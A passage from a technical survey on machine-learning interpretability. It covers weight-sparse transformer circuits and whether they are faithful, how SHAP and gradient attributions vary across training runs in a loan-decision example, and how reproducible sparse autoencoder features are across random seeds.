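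The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and nonzero weights scattered at random don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that work on dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with 60 trillion for the other units. Gao and colleagues therefore aim for an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

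### Explaining existing dense models

A circuit in a specially trained network doesn't explain the network that the bank already uses. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two networks with *bridges*. They trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with an encoder at each layer to convert dense activations to sparse ones and a decoder to convert them back. They trained for accurate conversion. They also ran hybrids, which use the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

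To test the bridges, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quote and set the sparse model's quote classifier to its value for a single quote. Passing this change through the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The tests used two hand-picked nodes and a four-layer dense model, so the result is only a first indication that the sparse circuits correspond to something in dense models.

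In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix $W$ of a trained dense network by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with such products and then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (26.8 million). The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

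The two models' circuits were comparable on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly changed its performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary. That model may have had no circuit for these tasks because it was trained too briefly to learn them. Gao and colleagues used a dataset of 35 billion tokens, about 12 times as large as this model's.

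### Are the circuits faithful?

A circuit can do a task without showing how the full network does it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with a constant average, is an imperfect test. A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces the activation with its value on some other text, so the replacement varies. In early experiments, their circuits did much worse on this test.

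The February 2026 replication found the circuits readable but gave four reasons to doubt that they are faithful:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher asked pruning for a circuit that follows male names with "is" and female names with "when". It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. The pruned version of the head attends to every token equally and still works, because the only value channels left respond to names and almost nothing else.
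- **Changed roles.** One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.
- **Wrong generalisation.** In the prompt "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the first name or choose the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it must have been using the first rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

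The last result is the most damaging, because the circuit makes a wrong prediction about the model it is supposed to explain. The result also shows that the explanation can change with the random seed even when nobody retrains the network.

However, the replication froze removed nodes at zero instead of at their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful but would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. The experiments therefore show that a variant of the pruning method can produce misleading circuits, and the researcher doesn't claim that they count against sparse training itself. The successful prediction about long lists is evidence that at least one of the original circuits describes the full network.

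Part of the cause may be the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the activations to a standard size. A pruned network has smaller activations, so this step amplifies whatever weak signals are left. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

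In reply to the replication, a researcher who works on splitting weights into simpler components reported the same problem in that work and suggested removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do the most damage. This would expose contributions that cancel out. Suppose three nodes outside the circuit contribute +3, −2 and −1 to a logit. Removing all three leaves the logit unchanged, so they seem irrelevant, but removing only the first lowers it by 3.

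Another exchange concerned earlier studies that found working circuits by pruning vision networks with random weights. One commenter argued that a large enough search will always find something that works by accident, and that this doesn't make the parts of a trained network meaningless. The commenter also thought the finding was the known result that random networks contain subnetworks that train well, but conceded that the circuits in these studies weren't trained at all.

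### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, explain individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, run the network on a broad sample of text like its training data, and record where the predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each as a small program, and the best rule becomes the explanation.

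To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage this repairs. They then restore it only where the rule does not apply and measure again. A rule is good if restoring the weight repairs at least 75% of the damage in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applies to no more than half of the text. For one weight in the Python model of Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from", and restoring the weight repaired 100% of the damage where the rule applied and 0% where it did not.

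The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights for which a rule also worked on new text. The stricter column includes only weights whose rules had a reliably high average score over ten new samples. The story models come from the February 2026 replication, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
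| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a shorter version for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports rates under the less strict test of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The rates are lower under the stricter test, but the gap between sparse and dense models is proportionally much wider. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models.

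Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the great majority of parameters as interpretable, but only because they count the zeros. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does. Most use a single token, which isn't always enough. For one weight in a string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

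The objections to pruning apply less to this method, because the rest of the network keeps running and can't take on a new role. But it can miss a weight that has the same function as another, since removing either one alone changes little.

### Would retraining give the same circuits?

Gao and colleagues don't report testing whether different random seeds produce the same circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) comes closest. It trained small models at five levels of sparsity with three random seeds, but its comparisons of circuit size combine the seeds, so they don't settle the question.

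Two results give reason to expect circuits to differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested models released by Gao and colleagues and found that a single sparse network uses different circuits for the same task when the prompts follow different templates. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a model trained from one additional seed reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, which relied on attention in the first layer instead of the second.

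On the other hand, sparse training might remove one source of disagreement. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks trained with different seeds learn the same features, but rotated relative to each other, so their weights look different. Rotating the sparse vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which needs two connections instead of one. A strict limit on the number of connections would rule out most of these rotations, although two networks could still put the same feature in different channels or solve the task in different ways.

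## Stability across training runs

Like circuits, attributions can change when a network is retrained, even if its accuracy stays the same. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this ambiguity the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose loss on new data is within a chosen tolerance $t$ of the lowest achievable loss $L^*$:

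$$\mathcal{R}_t = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + t\}$$

If the bank's best network is wrong about 10% of applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, every network that is wrong about at most 11% belongs to the set. Nobody can list all of these networks, so researchers train many and keep the ones that are accurate enough.

Accuracy depends only on a network's outputs, and networks can often be equally accurate while using different features. If most loan applicants with high debt also have low incomes, one network can reject them based on their debt and another based on their income. Two explanations of the same rejection can also differ because the explainer uses random samples, or because the bank replaced its neural network with another kind of model.

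### Random samples in the explainer

SHAP can give different explanations of an unchanged network. It estimates the effect of leaving out a feature by replacing the applicant's value with values from a sample of other cases, called the *background*. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose debt has a weight of −1 and the applicant's debt is 4. If the background average is 3, debt scores −1. If another sample has an average of 3.6, debt scores −0.4 and ranks below a feature that scores −0.6 with both samples.

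Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect of the background sample separately from the effect of retraining. They used five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, with backgrounds of 100 cases. In one set of runs they changed only the training seed, and in another only the background seed. Each set had five runs, giving ten pairs of explanations per person.

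Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the background sample on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 cases, but the background sample caused more on the two with about 45,000 cases. The worst results were for a Transformer trained on one of the large datasets, Give Me Some Credit. The feature with the highest score differed in 42.9% of the pairs, although the model, the borrower and the prediction were the same.

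The choice of measure could have hidden this disagreement. Hwang and colleagues compared it with the disagreement expected from randomly perturbed explanations. Practically no pair exceeded this benchmark when they measured disagreement by ℓ2 distance, but 49% of the pairs did for the same Transformer when they used overlap of the top three features.

A method that picks a more representative background lowered the figure from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the background with the centres of a few clusters made the explanations much more repeatable but changed what they measured. In 78% to 90% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, their top three features differed by more than the benchmark from those of an explanation based on the full training data. An explainer can therefore give consistent answers that differ from the one the bank wanted.

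Larger backgrounds reduce this kind of disagreement but take more computation. Even with a background of 100 cases, explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The plain input gradient needs no background, so any disagreement between two gradients comes from the networks.

### Random choices in training

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three random choices in training: the initial weights, the order of the training batches, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each choice, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that choice. They trained another 100 that differed in all three. They used small fully connected networks for three tabular datasets and a ResNet-20 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the top-k overlap of four attribution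 methods, including the gradient and IG, for pairs of networks that put the same input in the same class.

On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the lowest overlap. Changing everything gave similar results, so the initial weights seem to matter most. On images, the three choices differed less. The experiment can't show whether the data or the type of network explains this difference, since no dataset was used with both types.

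Networks in larger Rashomon sets didn't necessarily differ more in their predictions. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights gave the smallest sets, because accuracy varied more, but the networks in these sets differed most in their individual predictions. On CIFAR-10, up to about half of the test images received different predictions from at least two networks in the set. This measure is strict, since it counts an image even if only one network out of 100 differs from the rest.

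Adversarial training might make the explanations of retrained networks agree more. Swamy (2025) tested this in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, on networks that use students' clicks to predict whether they will pass an online course. For each course, she trained five networks with different seeds, both with and without adversarial examples. The explanations scored features by the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction.

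The naturally trained networks were about equally accurate, but their explanations differed a lot. For one course on signal processing, the time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and zero in another. Changing the explainer's seed instead of the network's had a much smaller effect.

On the same course, adversarial training cut the share of important features from 18% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. The scores also varied less between seeds on this course and one other, but results on the remaining courses were mixed or showed no improvement. With SHAP and another explainer, LIME, adversarial training gave no consistent benefit and sometimes increased the variation.

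Even the improvements don't establish that the networks agreed more, because Swamy measured the standard deviation of each feature's score across the five networks, which sparsity alone can lower. Suppose each network gives a score of 1 to one feature out of 100 and 0 to the rest, with a different feature scoring 1 in each network. The standard deviation is zero for 95 of the features, yet the networks have no important feature in common, which top-k overlap would have revealed.

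### The choice of model

Banks often choose between neural networks, decision trees and linear models on accuracy alone. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, argues that this choice also determines the explanation. The main experiment compared SHAP scores from four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, using only inputs that all five models put in the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

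A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other barely more than a neural network agreed with a tree-based model. So model type explains much of the disagreement between tree-based and linear models, but little of the disagreement involving neural networks.

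Thackshanaramana B mainly emphasizes another result. Two models trained with XGBoost (a popular tree-based method) using different seeds agreed perfectly, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged only 0.37. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical, and their agreement doesn't show that retraining is harmless, least of all for neural networks.

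The models also agreed only on the predicted class, so their probabilities could differ. If one model gives an applicant a 51% risk of default and another gives 95%, both predict default, but SHAP is explaining two very different outputs. Some of the disagreement between explanations may therefore come from different probabilities rather than different reasons for the same prediction.

### Two copies of the same feature

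Sparsity can worsen the disagreement between training runs. Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a payslip, and the two always match. A linear model gives these copies the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the best prediction requires a total weight of 1. Then (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and every other non-negative split fit the data equally well. They also all have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so an ℓ1 penalty doesn't distinguish between them.

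In natural training, the starting weights determine which copy becomes more important. Because the copies always have the same value, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays the same. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), they end at (0.7, 0.3), and the first copy is more important. Swapping the starting weights also swaps the final weights, which makes the second copy more important. The order of the batches doesn't affect the gap, which may partly explain why initial weights mattered most in Apicella and colleagues' tabular experiments.

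An ℓ2 penalty breaks the tie between the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The sum of the squared weights is 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so training always ends with an even split, apart from a slight shrinkage of both weights. The explanation is the same after every run, but it includes two features when one would be enough. Rewarding a high Gini index instead rules out the even split, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain equally good, so different runs can produce explanations that have no features in common.

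Adversarial training has the same problem. In a one-layer network, the adversarial loss with an ℓ∞ budget depends only on the score and the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so it is the same for every non-negative split. An ℓ2 budget would favour the even split, but it doesn't encourage sparsity. So the similar sparsity that Lunk and colleagues found across five seeds doesn't show that the networks relied on the same pixels.

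Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but neighbouring pixels are nearly so, as are many entries on a loan form. Given two near-copies, an ℓ1 penalty selects the one that happens to predict slightly better in the training sample, so training on a different sample may select the other.

### The theorem on sparse algorithms

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that no learning algorithm can be both sparse and stable, for particular definitions of both terms. An algorithm is sparse in their sense if, when the data contain two copies of a feature, it can find a solution that uses at most one of them. Their notion of stability is *uniform stability*. Write $h_S$ for the model trained on a set $S$ of $n$ examples, and $h_{S\setminus i}$ for the model trained without example $i$. The algorithm has a stability bound $\beta_n$ if

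$$|\ell(h_S,z)-\ell(h_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta_n$$

for every training set, every example left out and every possible test example $z$, where $\ell$ is the loss. A stable algorithm's bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The theorem shows that a sparse algorithm's bound does not.

The two records of income show why. Suppose the form and payslip give the same income for a million applicants, but for one more applicant the form gives 0 and the payslip gives 1. If the correct output for this applicant is 0, the weights (1, 0) predict it exactly and fit everyone else as well as (0, 1) does, so they are the best sparse solution. Without this applicant, (0, 1) is just as good, and if the algorithm picks it, the prediction for the same applicant becomes 1. Removing one record can therefore change a prediction completely, even when there are a billion others.

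An algorithm that always broke ties in favour of the first copy would have the same problem with an applicant whose two values were swapped. When an ℓ2 penalty of fixed strength is added to the average loss, the influence of one record shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much two training runs of a deep network will disagree. It covers the worst case, allowing any training set, including one constructed to create a tie, and any test example, including one in which the usually identical copies differ. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* gives conditions under which the lasso is robust to small changes in the data. The theorem also concerns changes in the loss after removing an example, not changes in the attribution after changing the seed. Its definition of sparsity requires discarding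 copies, so a network can have a high Gini index for each applicant without being sparse in this sense.

### Averaging, abstaining and grouping

The simplest remedy is to train several networks and average their attributions. For gradients, IG and exact SHAP values, the average equals the attribution of an ensemble that averages the networks' raw outputs. The average is therefore a valid explanation if the bank uses this ensemble for its decisions, but not if it uses only one of the networks.

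Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), the same weights an ℓ2 penalty gives, so the explanation becomes more stable but loses its sparsity. Averaging also requires many networks. If each network's weight falls on one of the two copies at random, the average weight of the first copy has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 25 networks and 0.05 with 100. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature is among the top k, or how much its score varies, because an average alone doesn't show how much the explanations differ.

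In 2021, Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed *selective ensembles*, which abstain when their networks disagree too much. Each network votes for a class, and a statistical test checks whether the winner's lead could be due to chance. With 20 networks and a 5% threshold, the ensemble refuses a loan if the vote is 15 to 5 for refusal, but at 14 to 6 it abstains and a loan officer decides. Black and colleagues proved a limit on how often two such ensembles make different predictions. They found that the attributions also became more consistent, but the proof doesn't cover attributions.

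Thackshanaramana B proposes a similar check for explanations, the average rank correlation between the attributions of all pairs of models that agree on the class. When this score was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data used to test them, so they may work less well on other data.

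Changing the network is another option. Fel and colleagues found that 1-Lipschitz networks gave more consistent explanations than ordinary networks of similar accuracy. They trained networks on different parts of the data and used two scores:

- *MeGe* (mean generalisability) is $1/(1+\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance between the explanations of two networks that both classify an image correctly. An average distance of 0.25 gives 0.8.
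- *ReCo* (relative consistency) measures how well a threshold on that distance separates pairs that are both correct from pairs in which only one is. It is 1 if the separation is perfect.

A constant explanation would get a perfect MeGe of 1, so the second score is necessary. Neither score measures sparsity, and the 1-Lipschitz restriction may make explanations less sparse. If the weights on the two copies of income have an ℓ2 length of at most 1, the response to income is largest when they are (0.71, 0.71). A network that must respond strongly to income will therefore use both copies.

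A more cautious approach is to report only what all the good models have in common. Laberge and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in the form of a *partial order*, which ranks one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does. Suppose three networks rank the loan features as follows:

- debt, income, job, address
- debt, job, income, address
- debt, income, address, job

All three rank debt first and income above address. The bank can report both facts, but not whether income matters more than time in the current job. Larger sets of models are likely to have less in common.

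A partial order would rank neither of the two records of income above the other. Adding their scores works better, because the total is 1 in every network. The explanation then treats the two records as a single reason, "income", which makes it both sparse and stable. This method requires knowing which features belong together. That is easy for two records of income but much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

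### Defect or true difference?

Two SHAP explanations of the same network can differ because they use different background samples. This disagreement is a defect of the explainer, and larger samples would bring the explanations closer together.

When two networks' explanations disagree, both may instead be correct. The network with weights (1, 0) ignores the payslip, and the one with (0, 1) ignores the form. If a typing error makes the two records differ, the networks may make different decisions about the same applicant. Forcing their explanations to agree would hide this from the bank.

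A reason that depends on the random seed gives the applicant poor guidance on what to change before applying again, even if it accurately describes the network. Swamy's interviews suggest that disagreement between models' reasons also reduces trust. Fifteen experts in education considered cases in which two sources gave different reasons for a judgment about a student. They trusted a pair of models less as the reasons diverged, but their trust in a pair of human teaching assistants did not fall.

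Apicella and colleagues caution that attributions may be noisy, so different attributions don't prove that two networks work differently. The bank can check by changing each network's top feature separately and watching both outputs. If each network responds mainly to its own top feature, the difference is real. If both respond in the same way to both changes, at least one of the attributions is probably wrong.

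## Sparse autoencoders and their dependence on the random seed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite the activations inside the bank's network as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Explanations that come from an SAE can therefore change from one SAE training run to the next, even if the bank never retrains its own network. Unlike weight-sparse training, SAE training does not change the network that makes the decisions.

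### How an SAE works

An SAE takes the activations of one layer as a vector $h$ and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. The function $\sigma$, which is ReLU in the simplest version, keeps the strengths from going negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths to reconstruct $h$. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as $h$ has entries. Training minimises

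$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $h$ is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can reconstruct $h$ exactly from the first two features, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a strength of 2. The ℓ1 norm of the strengths is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. Training has to keep every direction at length 1, or the SAE could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

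The ℓ1 penalty has two drawbacks. It shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the total loss in the example is lowest at a strength of 1.8, which doesn't fully reconstruct $h$. The penalty also controls the number of active features only indirectly. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on networks that solve physics equations, and a penalty of 0.02 left roughly 77 to 141 features active on average. A *TopK* SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

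### Matching two dictionaries

Two SAEs can learn the same features in a different order, so researchers have to pair the features before comparing them. They usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose feature A1 in one dictionary has cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with features B1 and B2 in another, and feature A2 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6. The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, only the first pair counts. A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest counterpart, so both A1 and A2 would match B1. In practice the two methods give nearly the same results.

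A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than two random activation vectors would typically be. These vectors have hundreds of entries, and random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. With 512 entries, the average absolute cosine is only about 0.035, according to Jedryszek and Crook (2026) in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*.

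Similar directions may still have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also compares how the output changes when each feature of a matched pair is removed. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

### How much two runs share

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, January 2025) compared TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. It counted a feature as shared only if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

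Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the texts that activate it, yet its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. A single SAE therefore misses many features that people could interpret.

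Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. A larger study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), supports this. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and compared them with other types of SAE. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The table also gives the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature.

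| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active features, the ReLU SAE is far more stable than the TopK one, but its explained variance is six points lower. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. Longer training helps, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

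Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse, with TopK SAEs among the most consistent of the seven types they tested on Pythia 160M. For each type, they chose the settings that gave the most consistent features. They also averaged the cosines over all features, which lowers the scores of ReLU SAEs because many of their features almost never activate. The ranking of SAE types therefore seems to depend on the settings and on how the measure treats rare features.

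They also offer a theoretical argument for TopK. If every activation vector is an exact combination of $k$ features, and no two such combinations give the same vector, then enough data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. For $F$ features, the guarantee requires $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ suitable examples. That is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and more than any possible dataset could contain for a real SAE. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so we can infer little from the theorem about how consistent they will be.

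### What the unstable features contain

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the useful signal. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

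An unstable feature may belong to one of several equally good descriptions of the same activations. Suppose part of the network's activity lies in a plane. One SAE learns three directions in it, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any point in the plane from at most two features with positive strengths. A point at 0 degrees needs one feature from the first SAE but two from the second, and the reverse is true at 60 degrees. If the activity is spread evenly around the plane, neither set is sparser overall. Yet the nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so under the usual threshold the SAEs have no features in common.

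Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a common plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also lay largely in the same subspace. But that subspace had an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of an average vector's squared length. The researchers say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

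A control experiment shows why it is worth measuring stability as well as scoring automatic descriptions. When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, but the feature descriptions could still score highly.

### Larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (October 2026) reported in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* how many features two seeds shared at three dictionary sizes. They trained TopK SAEs on the output of Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into a single vector. They matched features by decoder direction only, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7.

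| Dictionary size | Active features ($k$) | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The sharp fall in overlap at the largest size in the table may not be due to size alone, because $k$ also doubled. Paulo and Belrose found that raising either one reduces the overlap. All three SAEs also had the same number of training steps, which may be too few for the largest.

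The number of matched features in the table rises with each increase in SAE size, even as their share falls. This suggests a milder reading than Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues explain the rising number and falling share with a theory in which the model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features. A dictionary too small for all of them learns the most common ones first, and larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. As the theory predicts, 72.6% of the features in the dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Song and colleagues also found that common features are more reproducible. The average cosine between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. The theory assumes that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues have yet to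 test it on the activations inside a language model.

### Penalising the weights

One way to make SAEs more reproducible is to add a penalty on their weights, as Jedryszek and Crook did in March 2026:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F^2\big)$$

If training keeps every decoder direction at length 1, the second norm is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the proportion of active-dictionary features shared across seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, rose from under 2% to about 35%.

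This share leaves out features that training has effectively switched off, and the penalty switched off about 90% of all features. With $k = 40$, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. The starting share was also very low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a somewhat larger model.

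Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to check. They show the effect on reconstruction only in charts, where SAEs with the penalty often achieve some of the best combinations of scores. They also tried to steer the language model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but they tested only features with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had none.

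### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can place a feature's direction anywhere, even where there are no activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the dictionary $D$, whose rows are the directions, to

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1,\quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert_2^2\le\delta$$

The rows of $C$ are the centres of 32,000 clusters of real activations. Each feature is a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction from $\Lambda$. For example, if the centres are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the average is (0.7, 0.3). No weighted average of these two centres can equal (−1, 0), which is far from both. The correction avoids most of the loss in accuracy that a strict average would cause.

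On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was 0.93 for the restricted SAE, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, with explained variance falling from 89.5% to 89.3%. On collages of known objects, the restricted SAE also identified individual objects more accurately, at 94% compared with 81%.

Part of the gain in stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres instead of random directions. If all runs use the same centres, they start with the same dictionary. A shared start can matter a great deal. Paulo and Belrose discount an earlier finding that SAEs from different layers matched well, because all those SAEs had started from the same seed. The restricted dictionary's directions also resemble each other more than an ordinary SAE's do,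 which makes a high average cosine between runs easier to reach.

### Pooling runs and reporting consistency

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features of SAEs from several runs, remove near-duplicates, initialize a new SAE with the features that recur most often, and train it briefly. The new SAE has mostly stable features and explains nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. The final training also makes some features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

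Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside sparsity and reconstruction error. For two dictionaries of $F$ features with directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$, they propose the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

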